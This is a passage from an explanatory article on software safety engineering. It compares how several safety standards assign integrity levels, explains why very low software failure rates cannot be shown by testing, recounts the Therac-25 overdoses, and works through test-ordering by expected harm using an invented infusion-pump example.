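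Two failures with the same severity can get very different levels. Loss of steering at motorway speed would probably rate S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10 and give ASIL D, the strictest level. An engine that stalls on a railway crossing and won't restart is also S3, because a collision with a train would be fatal, but the exposure is E1 because few drivers ever stall on a crossing. If fewer than 90% of drivers could get clear in time, the controllability is C3, the total is 7, and the function gets ASIL A. If at least 90% could, the controllability is C2, the total is 6, and the function is rated QM, which means it gets no ASIL.

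The level affects testing directly. ISO 26262 highly recommends branch coverage, which is much like DO-178C's decision coverage, from ASIL B up, but highly recommends MC/DC only for ASIL D.

Exposure is a usage frequency, but it measures how often a driving situation occurs, not how often the input that triggers a fault occurs. If a software fault disables the steering only after a rare sequence of sensor readings, engineers still rate the exposure by how often people drive at motorway speed. The rare trigger doesn't lower the level, because engineers assume in the analysis that the malfunction happens.

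An analyst can still lower the exposure rating by describing the situation too narrowly. Driving in rain is common, but doing so at night, round a bend, towards an oncoming lorry is rare. If an analyst split wet-weather driving into a hundred such cases and rated each separately, all of them could get E1 even though their combined exposure was high. ISO 26262 requires engineers to make sure that the level of detail in the list of situations doesn't inappropriately lower the safety integrity level.

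Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, engineers start with the risk that people would tolerate and work back to the reliability they need, expressed as a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as an emergency shutdown system, they consider how often it will have to act and how likely it is to fail when it does. For a system that is always in control, they limit the rate of dangerous failures. In the 2010 edition, that limit lies between one failure per million hours and one per 100,000 hours for SIL 1, and each higher level is ten times as strict.

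The infusion pump's dose control is of the second kind. Suppose, using invented figures, that society tolerates five fatal overdoses per billion hours of pumping, and that one dangerous failure in ten kills the patient because nurses and alarms catch the others. The software and hardware together may then have up to 50 dangerous failures per billion hours, which falls within SIL 3. If the limiter reduces the chance that a dangerous failure kills the patient from one in ten to one in 1,000, the permitted failure rate rises to 5,000 per billion hours, which falls within SIL 1. Severity affects the tolerable rate of fatal overdoses, which would be lower if one failure could kill a hundred people.

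IEC 61508 applies the numerical target to random hardware failures, for which engineers can calculate a rate, and uses the SIL to select methods for the software. Nobody therefore has to measure a rate of 50 failures per billion hours in the software. The standard highly recommends full statement coverage from SIL 2, branch coverage from SIL 3 and MC/DC at SIL 4. Developers calculate the risk to determine the level and then work through a list of methods, much as they would under DO-178C.

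### The same overdose under six schemes

The table below applies the standards to the pump's dose-control function to show how much their schemes differ, though a pump maker would not use an aircraft or car standard. It assumes that the software drives the motor, that nothing else can stop an overdose in time, and that the overdose could kill the patient. For ISO 26262, it also assumes that a patient is connected for more than a tenth of the time the pump is on. The IEC 61508 result instead uses the invented figures above, in which nurses and alarms catch most failures. The last three columns show the three quantities that people call "frequency".

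| Scheme | Result | Usage frequency | Failure probability | Chance that a failure ends in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Index 1 | No | No | Partly, as the degree of control |
| DO-178C | Level B | No | No | Partly, in judging how well the crew could cope |
| IEC 62304 | Class C | No separate rating | Assumed to be 1 | Yes, after external controls |
| FDA (2023) | Enhanced | No | No | Partly, as a "probable" risk before controls |
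| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | Yes, for situations | Malfunction assumed | Yes, as controllability |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 3 | Yes, as demands or hours of operation | Set as a target | Yes |

The Level B result arises because the standards define the worst harm differently. Rushby notes that the European rules describe a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. An overdose kills one patient, so it fits the next class down, "hazardous". In the military standard and IEC 62304, a single death is enough for the top category. Two engineers who agree on what the overdose would do can therefore grade it differently if they use different standards.

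The limiter changes some of the results in the table. It could lower the IEC 62304 class from C to A and, on the invented figures, the SIL from 3 to 1. The FDA's documentation level stays the same, and so does the military index, because a catastrophic hazard gets index 1 whether the software is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Under the aviation and car standards, engineers may be able to split the requirement between the software and the limiter, each at a lower level, if they can show the two are independent.

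None of the schemes lowers the level because nurses rarely make the correction that drops the decimal point. The operational profile would list that correction as a rare input, but no scheme uses the profile to set the level. The schemes differ in how they treat people's exposure to harm and the chance that something else prevents it. Testers need another way to choose which entries to try first.

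### What carries over to machine learning

Severity is as easy to grade for a neural network as for ordinary code, since a wrong dose does the same harm whichever produced it. The standards' lists of tests are harder to apply to neural networks. A neural network computes its output by repeating the same arithmetic with a large set of numbers learned from data. It contains few if-then decisions, so a single input can execute nearly every statement. Full structural coverage would therefore show very little about how the network behaves on other inputs.

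For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which the organisation issues ahead of a possible full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and has no separate scale of integrity levels for AI. Engineers derive an AI component's safety requirements, and their ASILs, from those of the vehicle. They then have to manage the data, test the component and argue that the evidence is good enough. Developers must supply much of the reasoning that links the ASIL to a particular amount of testing.

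European aviation regulators have taken a similar approach. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA used the assurance level from the ordinary safety assessment to decide which objectives apply to a machine-learning component. It replaced part of the usual chain from requirements to code with "learning assurance", which covers data selection, training and checks on the trained model. EASA published a formal proposal, *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*, in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to adapt the general framework to particular branches of aviation. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body behind ED-12C, has been drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems.

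EASA also assigns AI systems a level based on their role. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as part of a team, and Level 3 systems act with more autonomy. The 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. The levels resemble the military's control categories and are easy to confuse with severity, but a Level 1 system can still contribute to a fatal accident if the pilot relies on bad advice.

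In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices, the FDA kept the two documentation levels from 2023 and asked manufacturers for more evidence about the model, including where the training and test data came from and how well the device works for different groups of patients. An average over all patients can hide poor results in a small group, so the FDA is in effect asking manufacturers to examine some less frequent cases separately. However, these cases are grouped by type of patient rather than by the harm an error would do.

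The US military has kept its existing matrix. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for defence purchasing staff, notes that programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons within the same system safety process. A neural network that could fire a weapon without anyone able to intervene would get index 1, which requires an analysis of the code, but even reading every line would not show an analyst which targets the network would mistake for a threat.

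## Why is the probability of a software failure hard to measure?

Several standards leave out the probability of a software failure, or set it to 1, because of doubts that anyone could measure it. The main obstacle is the amount of testing required. If each use of a program takes a second, testers can show overnight that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to run it for hundreds of thousands of years.

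### How many tests without a failure

Suppose testers run the infusion pump on entries drawn at random from real use. Suppose also that it has the same chance *p* of failing on each entry, whatever happened on the others. The chance that it gets through *n* entries without a failure is

**(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)**

The testers want to claim that the pump's failure probability is below *p*. They decide to accept a chance of at most *a* that a pump no better than *p* would slip through, so they set e^(−pn) equal to *a* and solve for *n*:

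**n = ln(1/a) / p**

Statisticians call 1 − *a* the confidence. For a claim of one failure in 10,000 at 99% confidence, the multiplier is ln(100), or about 4.6, so testers need about 46,000 entries in a row without a failure. An automatic rig trying one entry a second would finish in about 13 hours. At 95% confidence, the multiplier drops to 3.0. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same two multipliers for the reliability targets in IEC 61508.

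| Claim | Failure-free testing needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 failure in 1,000 uses | 4,600 uses |
| Less than 1 failure in 10,000 uses | 46,000 uses |
| Less than 1 failure in a million hours | 4.6 million hours, or 525 years |
| Less than 1 failure in a billion hours | 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years |

The last row shows the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Testing to that limit would take 52 years even with 10,000 copies running at once. The enormous test mileages that researchers calculate for automated cars come from the same formula. If the software fails during the test, the testers have to fix it and, strictly speaking, start counting again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

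In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait for failures to appear. Their example is a flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second and may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Assuming every input has the same chance of causing a failure, that chance can be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. With ten copies of a program at this limit on test, the first failure would take 114,000 years on average. Butler and Finelli noted that the problem would be harder if the chance of failure changed from input to input.

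One failure would also be weak evidence of how reliable the system is. If testers used a test that stopped at the first failure and rejected a good system only 5% of the time, they would accept a system ten times too unreliable more than half the time. To cut that chance to 1%, they would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

### What a clean record is worth

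A confidence of 99% means that a pump whose failure rate is right at the limit would fail the test 99 times in 100. It doesn't tell a nurse about to connect a patient how likely this pump is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered that question with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in.

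They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate, that the tests resemble real use and that the software has run for a time *t₀* without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is then

**((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵏ**

where *b* and *k* describe what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts from a particular kind of complete ignorance (*b* = 0 and *k* = 1), this reduces to

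**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To show that it has an even chance of lasting another billion hours, an observer first has to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

Someone who starts with a stronger belief that the software is reliable can conclude more from a test, but the conclusion then comes mostly from that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer can test the software for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that critics could dispute how the formula represents ignorance, but that no such adjustment would close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

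A good development process is unlikely to justify a strong prior belief that the next product will meet its reliability target. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that had met its target in all *n* of its past projects. With no other evidence about the method, the chance that it succeeds on the next project is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one-in-12 chance of missing the target. Few companies could even establish that ten earlier products had achieved a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

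DO-178 prescribes a process. Its committee explained that it had looked at ways of estimating the probability of software errors and found none trustworthy enough for certification. Littlewood and Strigini quoted this explanation and considered the process an insufficient substitute for such an estimate.

### Two shortcuts that fall short

*Reliability growth models* use the record of failures during testing. As testers fix the faults behind those failures, the time between failures grows, and the model extrapolates the trend. Littlewood and Strigini thought such models often gave accurate predictions for modest reliability targets. They also used data from a command and control system to show that further testing brings diminishing returns. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing grew nearly 12-fold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, while the estimated mean time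 to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054.

Random testing finds the most frequently triggered faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and matters less to the failure rate. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for a small experimental program, whose failure probability had dropped below one in 1,000 inputs by the sixth bug. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach Butler and Finelli's flight-control target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

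Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to mishandle the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

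Testing whether the versions fail independently has the same problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. Engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

### A result that holds for one pattern of use

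These calculations require testers to draw inputs in the same proportions as real use, so the operational profile has to be right. Suppose the profile lists the correction that loses the decimal point as one entry in a million, and the pump fails on it every time. Testers who ran 46,000 random entries would have a 95% chance of never trying it. They would then claim less than one failure in 10,000 entries, which would be correct for that profile. On a ward where nurses make the correction once in 100 entries, the pump would fail at 100 times the claimed limit.

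Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the tests or service records. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs. The service records don't contain that combination, because nobody thinks of maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment happens to send it occasionally, the software will stop doing its job each time, even though the two patterns of use differ only in that combination.

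They also require that somebody notice every failure. A record with no reported failures is weaker evidence if users could have mistaken a failure for something else.

### The Therac-25

Both problems arose with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to keep the beam safe. On the Therac-25, AECL left out some of this hardware and relied more on software.

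In March 1983, AECL had analysed the machine with a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analysts gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" four in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The analysts had also excluded any remaining software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, so the figures apparently covered only computer hardware faults.

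AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if the machine had never failed in that time, the test-length formula would justify 99% confidence only in a failure rate below about one per 590 hours.

In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software checked for changes only during the first part of that time. The software therefore set one part of the machine for the corrected entry and another part for the original one. The patient should have received 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later.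 Three weeks after the first overdose, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

Operators often typed "x" by mistake because most treatments used X-rays, but they less often corrected it so quickly. This operator had become fast through experience. The centre had treated more than 500 patients in the two years before the first accident. Even if nothing had gone wrong with any of them, by Littlewood and Strigini's rule the chance of treating 500 more without a failure would have been only even. After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the error. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced it with the operator's help, but he had to practise to type fast enough.

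The Therac-20 contained the same fault, but its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance. At the University of Chicago, a new class of students could blow the machine's fuses and breakers three times a week, and then the problem would disappear for months. A physicist there traced this to the unusual ways beginners edited their entries. The same code failed more or less often depending on who was using it.

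AECL also made a bad estimate that delayed discovery of the danger. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company modified the machines and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least "five orders of magnitude". That December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed an unexplained striped burn. According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital's physicist later gave AECL's figure as a reason the staff had not suspected the machine. AECL had also told the hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about Hamilton.

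Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that many hardware engineers and some software engineers still trusted software enough to remove hardware protection.

### From an unknown probability to a probability of one

After the accidents, AECL carried out a new safety analysis, which Leveson and Turner describe in a sidebar, *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*. This time the company used the machine's record to set a failure rate of one in 10,000 per hour for every kind of software event. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate.

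AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the most dangerous parts of the code. The consultant found no sequence of steps that would go wrong in the functions that spread the electron beam and select its energy, but the code was too complex for much confidence in that result. Because of this doubt and the possible harm to patients, AECL added interlocks that worked independently of the computer.

The company had, in effect, stopped relying on an estimate for those two functions and designed the machine as if the software would fail. IEC 62304 turns this approach into a general rule. The argument for it has five premises:

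1. Engineers have to choose a level of rigour before they have a record of the software's failures.
2. No practical amount of testing, and no record of past projects, could demonstrate a failure probability as low as the worst hazards require.
3. If engineers enter a low probability without such evidence, they reduce the required work on the strength of a guess.
4. A guess that is too high wastes effort. A guess that is too low leads to less testing of software that can kill, which also makes it less likely that anyone will discover the mistake.
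5. No probability is greater than 1, so engineers who use 1 can't underestimate the risk by being too optimistic about the software.

When setting the level of rigour, engineers should therefore assume that the software will fail, and base the level on the harm that failure would cause and on any protection outside the software.

This is sound as a cautious rule, but premise 2 is narrower than it looks. Testers who can't demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours may still have good evidence for one in 10,000 uses. Ward staff would notice within a morning if a pump failed on every entry. The value of 1 is therefore an upper limit, and treating it as an estimate distorts comparisons between components. Suppose the display fails once in 100 uses and the dose control once in 10 million. Setting both to 1 overstates the dose control's expected loss relative to the display's by a factor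 of 100,000.

The argument also applies only to the software's failure probability, *f* in the expected-loss formula. It doesn't justify ignoring usage frequency, which a hospital can often measure from the pump's logs. Car makers already treat the two separately under ISO 26262. Because the rule gives every test case in a component the same failure probability, it can't help testers decide which case to run first.

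### Where measurement works

If a standard tells teams to assume that software will fail, they have little reason to collect statistical evidence, even when they could. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued that reliability figures help to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He demonstrated that engineers could produce such figures in at least one meaningful case but doubted that this would be practical in every case. He therefore expected that standards would not require them, and thought that a team that only followed its standard might miss a chance to reduce risk.

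Littlewood and Strigini considered it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers set them for everything else. Ladkin and Littlewood believe that developers should routinely demonstrate the reliability that a safety integrity level implies, although they knew of very few adequate demonstrations.

A very low failure probability is easiest to measure in systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly, such as an emergency shutdown system. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. They warned that this was optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and testers also have to check every answer. Testing can't be sped up this way for a flight-control system, which needs ten inputs a second.

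The managers of the Space Shuttle's flight software used failure predictions for a less demanding purpose. Schneidewind proposed that the predicted number of remaining failures should be below one and that the predicted time to the next failure should exceed the length of the mission, eight days in his example. For one version of the software, the predicted number of remaining failures fell below one after 57 test intervals of 30 days each, or about 4.7 years of continuous running.

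The mission-length criterion is weak if the software only just meets it. With a constant failure rate, a system whose average time to failure equals the length of the mission will fail during 63% of missions. Schneidewind also assumed that versions which had run for years without a new failure had no failures remaining, which is hard to reconcile with faults that appear once in 5,000 years. He presented the models as one of several tools, alongside inspections and reviews, and thought experience and judgement were perhaps the most important.

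Service history can supply far more operating hours than a laboratory. If 100,000 pumps each ran for 2,000 hours a year without a single failure, one year would support a claim of at most about one failure per 43 million hours, at 99% confidence. But patients would have been exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulated. The claim would also depend on hospitals reporting every failure and on future use matching past use.

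Ladkin and Littlewood mention later Bayesian research that combines a failure-free record with evidence that the software may contain no faults at all. Suppose reviewers can justify a 90% probability that a program has no fault that matters, and the program then passes a long test. If it does have such faults, roughly the worst case is a failure rate that gives it an even chance of surviving the test and an even chance of surviving an equally long period afterwards. The chance that it is faulty, passes and then fails is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Dividing by the chance of passing, 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, gives a 2.6% chance that a program that has passed will fail in the second period. The program therefore has about a 97% chance of running as long again, compared with 50% for an observer who starts from ignorance. The improvement depends entirely on the 90%, which reviewers would need good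 evidence to support.

Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let engineers claim a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, however good it seemed. About 46,000 failure-free tests can support a claim at that limit. If a plant's protection system must fail no more than once in 10 million demands, its designers have to add a separate safety mechanism that lowers the failure probability by the remaining factor of 1,000, and show that this mechanism is unlikely to fail at the same time as the software.

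## Which order of testing removes the most expected harm?

A team with time for 10,000 tests can choose the ones that remove the most expected harm, even though that many tests can't show that a fatal overdose from the infusion pump is rare enough. The best choice depends on how much harm each fault does in use and how likely a test is to reveal it.

### 10,000 tests drawn from ordinary use

Let *q* be the chance that one use of the pump, picked at random, triggers a particular fault and makes the pump fail. This is the usage frequency multiplied by the failure probability. The chance that at least one of *n* tests drawn from real use reveals the fault is

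**1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

because (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that every test misses it. The table applies the formula to the pump's three faults, with the same invented figures as before and *n* = 10,000. It assumes that the team fixes every fault it finds, so the loss left is the original expected loss multiplied by the chance of missing the fault.

| Fault | *q* | Chance of finding it | Expected loss before testing | Expected loss left |
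|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display fault | 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 10,000 | 0 |
| Late alarm | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 | 36,800 |
| Tenfold overdose | 1 in a million | 1% | 50,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | | | 160,000 | 86,300 |

More than half of the expected loss remains. The team has a 99% chance of finding the display fault within about 460 tests, and the other 9,500 barely raise that chance. The team would need 4.6 million tests to have the same chance of finding the overdose fault.

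### 500 tests aimed at the overdose

Suppose an analyst starts from the overdose and asks what could make the motor run ten times too fast. One possible cause is a lost decimal point, so the testers write *targeted tests* that enter a rate with a decimal point and then correct it in different ways and at different speeds. If one in 100 of these tests triggers the fault, 500 of them have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding it.

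The team can make room for the targeted tests by dropping 500 of the ordinary ones. Its chance of finding the late alarm then falls from 63% to 61%, which leaves about 1,900 more units of expected loss. But the targeted tests remove about 49,000 units, so about 39,000 remain instead of 86,000.

If the team runs all 10,000 tests, their order makes no difference to that total. It does make a difference if a manager stops the testing early:

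| Order | Expected loss left after 500 tests | After all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests only | 145,000 | 86,000 |
| 9,500 ordinary tests, then 500 targeted | 145,000 | 39,000 |
| 500 targeted tests, then 9,500 ordinary | 110,000 | 39,000 |

To work out what the next test is worth, the team can multiply each fault's expected loss by the chance that the fault is still in the software and by the chance that the test reveals it, then add up the results for all the faults. At the start, a targeted test is worth 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 units. An ordinary test is worth about 110, of which 100 come from the display fault. If the team plans the tests in advance, the 150th targeted test is also worth only about 110, because an earlier one will probably have found the overdose fault already. The team could start mixing in ordinary tests at that point.

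The late alarm has the largest expected loss of the three faults, but it adds only 10 units to the value of an ordinary test because such a test is so unlikely to reveal it. Ranking the faults by expected loss therefore doesn't show which tests to run first. If the team could build tests that each had a 1 in 100 chance of triggering the late alarm, each would be worth 1,000 units at the start and should come before the overdose tests. After 500 late-alarm tests, 500 overdose tests and 9,000 ordinary tests, about 600 of the original 160,000 units of expected loss would remain.

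### What would reverse the advice

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- All three faults exist, and each has a fixed chance of showing up on a test, whatever happened on the others.
- The operational profile is accurate.
- Testers notice every failure, and every repair works without adding a new fault.
- Every test costs the same.
- The hazard analysis has led testers to the right trigger.

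The advice can reverse even if only the last assumption is wrong. Suppose the analyst suspects the wrong keys, and only one targeted test in 100,000 triggers the overdose. Running 500 targeted tests then removes about 250 units of expected loss, while the 500 ordinary tests they replace would have removed about 1,900, so the team should keep the ordinary tests. The two options remove the same expected loss when about one targeted test in 13,000 triggers the overdose.

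The advice is less sensitive to the other assumptions. A hazard analysis may identify a danger even though the software contains no fault that leads to it. If targeted tests would trigger such a fault once in 100 tests, running 500 of them is worthwhile as long as the fault has more than about a 4% chance of existing, assuming the alarm fault certainly exists. Running some targeted tests is better than running none unless each one costs more than about 130 ordinary tests.

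Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, give reasons to doubt the assumption about noticing and repairing failures. Testers can't be confident that any particular repair works. To run many thousands of tests, they also need an automatic checker, which can usually confirm only some of the conditions that a correct result must meet. If the pump's checker notices half of the late alarms, the chance that 10,000 ordinary tests expose the fault falls from 63% to 39%. People can more easily examine the results of 500 targeted tests themselves, which is another advantage of those tests.

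### The case for following use

Musa (1993) gave a practical argument for following the operational profile. Managers often ship software when the schedule runs out, whether or not testing is complete. If testers have followed the profile, the operations customers use most will have had the most testing by then, and the software will be about as reliable as the team could have made it in the time available.

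*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) describes a procedure in which testers choose cases in proportion to use, record the running time between failures, and continue until the failure rate estimated by a statistical model is low enough. In the paper's example, testers saw 98 failures in about 11 hours of computer time, and the estimated failure rate fell from 13 an hour to 0.85. The model predicted that they would reach their target of 0.05 an hour after another five hours and five more failures.

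Musa and Ackerman let testers depart from actual use by cutting down on repeated cases that were unlikely to reveal anything new, which made testing twice as fast in their example. They also recommended sorting failures into severity classes. The pump's makers could then see how much of the failure rate comes from dangerous failures, but this would not help them find the overdose, because tests in proportion to use would still have only a 1% chance of triggering it.

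The best-known evidence for ordering tests by frequency of use comes from Edward Adams, who studied the failure records of large IBM software products in 1984. According to Hatton's summary, around 2% of the faults caused most of the failures that users saw. The same study also found the faults mentioned earlier, which each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from fixing a small number of frequently triggered faults. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so fixing a harmless fault that almost never shows up could make a product worse.

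Adams counted failures, though, not the harm they did. His rarest faults were also rare only for a single installation. If 100,000 pumps each run for 2,000 hours a year, they accumulate nearly 23,000 years of operation annually, and a fault that appears once in 5,000 years will appear four or five times a year. A computing centre could ignore a fault it might never meet, but a pump maker could not if each failure killed a patient.

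### Finding failures and improving reliability

A test method can find many failures without making the software much more reliable. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) therefore judged methods by how likely the program was to fail in use after testers had fixed what they found. Most earlier comparisons had used the chance of finding at least one failure.

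They compared *operational testing*, which draws inputs from the operational profile, with *debug testing*, in which testers go looking for failures. Targeted tests are a form of debug testing. Suppose a program has one fault, which an operational test reveals with probability *q* and a debug test with probability *d*. If the budget allows *T*ᴿ operational tests or *T*ᴰ debug tests, and both probabilities are small, debug testing is better when

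**d × Tᴰ > q × Tᴿ**

For the pump's overdose, the left side is 0.01 × 500 = 5 for the targeted tests, and the right side is 0.000001 × 10,000 = 0.01 for the whole budget of ordinary tests.

When a program has several faults, testers can find many failures and still improve the program very little. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers find and fix one failure after another that would rarely have occurred in use, while the fault that causes most of the trouble remains.

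Which method is better can also change during testing. In one of the paper's examples, a program has one large fault that causes failure once in 1,000 uses and 19 small faults that each do so once in 10,000. Debug testers divide their tests equally among 20 groups of inputs, one for each fault. One test in 20 reveals the large fault in its group, but only one in 100,000 reveals a small fault in its group. The figures below give the average remaining chance of failure per use.

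| Number of tests | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

Debug testing removes more expected harm at first because it soon finds the large fault. Operational testing later catches up and starts to remove the small faults, which debug testing almost never finds. Testers can't predict this crossover because it depends on faults they haven't found.

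Frankl and colleagues also considered how to divide a fixed total chance of detection among the faults. With only one test, all of it should go to the fault with the highest failure rate. As the number of tests grows, the best division gives more to faults with lower failure rates and approaches an equal share for every fault.

They left severity out of the analysis and suggested applying the results to each severity class separately. The reasoning about dividing effort also works with expected loss in place of failure rate. Suppose the pump's testers had, for each fault, a test with a 1 in 100 chance of triggering it. If they planned in advance, they would give the first 69 tests to the late alarm, which would on average halve its expected loss and bring it level with the overdose. They would then split the next 320 equally between those two faults, until the expected loss from each was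 down to 10,000 units. Only then would the display fault get its first test. The plan starts with the fault that has the highest expected loss, as a ranking would, but it doesn't finish with one fault before starting on the next.

Debug testing also gives testers no estimate of how reliable the software is in use, so the pump's 500 targeted tests would not count towards the 46,000 failure-free entries that support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000. A team that needs both the repair and the claim has to run both kinds of test.

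### Putting a cost on each failure

Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses are equally reliable by the usual measure, even if one garbles a display and the other kills a patient. In *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, Gutjahr (1995) instead proposed measuring unreliability by the expected cost of failure in use, which is the same as expected loss. He then looked for the mix of tests that would estimate this cost most precisely.

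That mix differs from ordinary use. Testers can choose costly cases more often than they occur and then correct the estimate for having done so, and the estimate is most precise if they choose each class of input in proportion to

**usage frequency × cost of failure × √(failure probability)**

Testers don't know the failure probabilities in advance. If they have no reason to think one class more likely to fail than another, they can leave out those probabilities and choose classes by frequency times severity.

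For example, suppose one pump entry in 1,000 is a correction and the rest are plain entries. A failure causes 50,000 units of harm on a correction and 1 unit on a plain entry. Frequency times harm is then 50 for corrections and about 1 for plain entries, so 98% of the tests should be corrections. If testers followed the operational profile, only 0.1% of the tests would be corrections. If a failure on a correction caused 1,000 units of harm instead, frequency times harm would be about 1 for both types of entry, and testers should divide their tests about equally between them.

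In 1996 Elaine Weyuker proposed something similar for load testing, which checks how a system copes with heavy traffic. She added the cost of failure to a method for generating load tests automatically and to a measure of reliability. Both proposals require someone to assign a cost to each kind of failure. Gutjahr's mix also serves to measure the expected cost, and the best tests for measuring that cost may not be the best for finding the faults that cause it.

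### How scores put the wrong fault first

Many companies use scores instead of estimated frequencies and losses. In the car industry and elsewhere, engineers doing failure modes and effects analysis have traditionally rated each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often its cause arises) and for detection (how likely existing checks are to miss it, with 10 the worst). They multiply the three ratings to get the *risk priority number*, or RPN, and work on the failures with the highest RPNs first.

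Here is how the pump's faults might score:

| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Expected loss per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late alarm | 8 | 5 | 5 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Display fault | 4 | 10 | 4 | 160 | 10,000 |
| Tenfold overdose | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 | 50,000 |

The overdose ranks last, even though it has the worst severity and detection ratings and five times the expected loss of the display fault. A company that acted only on numbers above 150 would fix the display fault but not the overdose.

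The scores compress very large differences. An overdose is 50,000 times as bad as a garbled display, but its severity score is only 2.5 times as high. The display fails 10,000 times as often, but its occurrence score is only five times as high. A score of 10 means only "worse than 9", so multiplying it by another score has no definite meaning.

If each step on a scale stood for the same ratio, such as a tenfold increase, engineers could add the scores, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. With one point for each factor of ten in frequency and in loss, the late alarm gets 5.0, the overdose 4.7 and the display 4.0, which is the order of their expected losses. The car standard ISO 26262 has a table that works like this kind of addition, though its ratings don't all go up in equal ratios.

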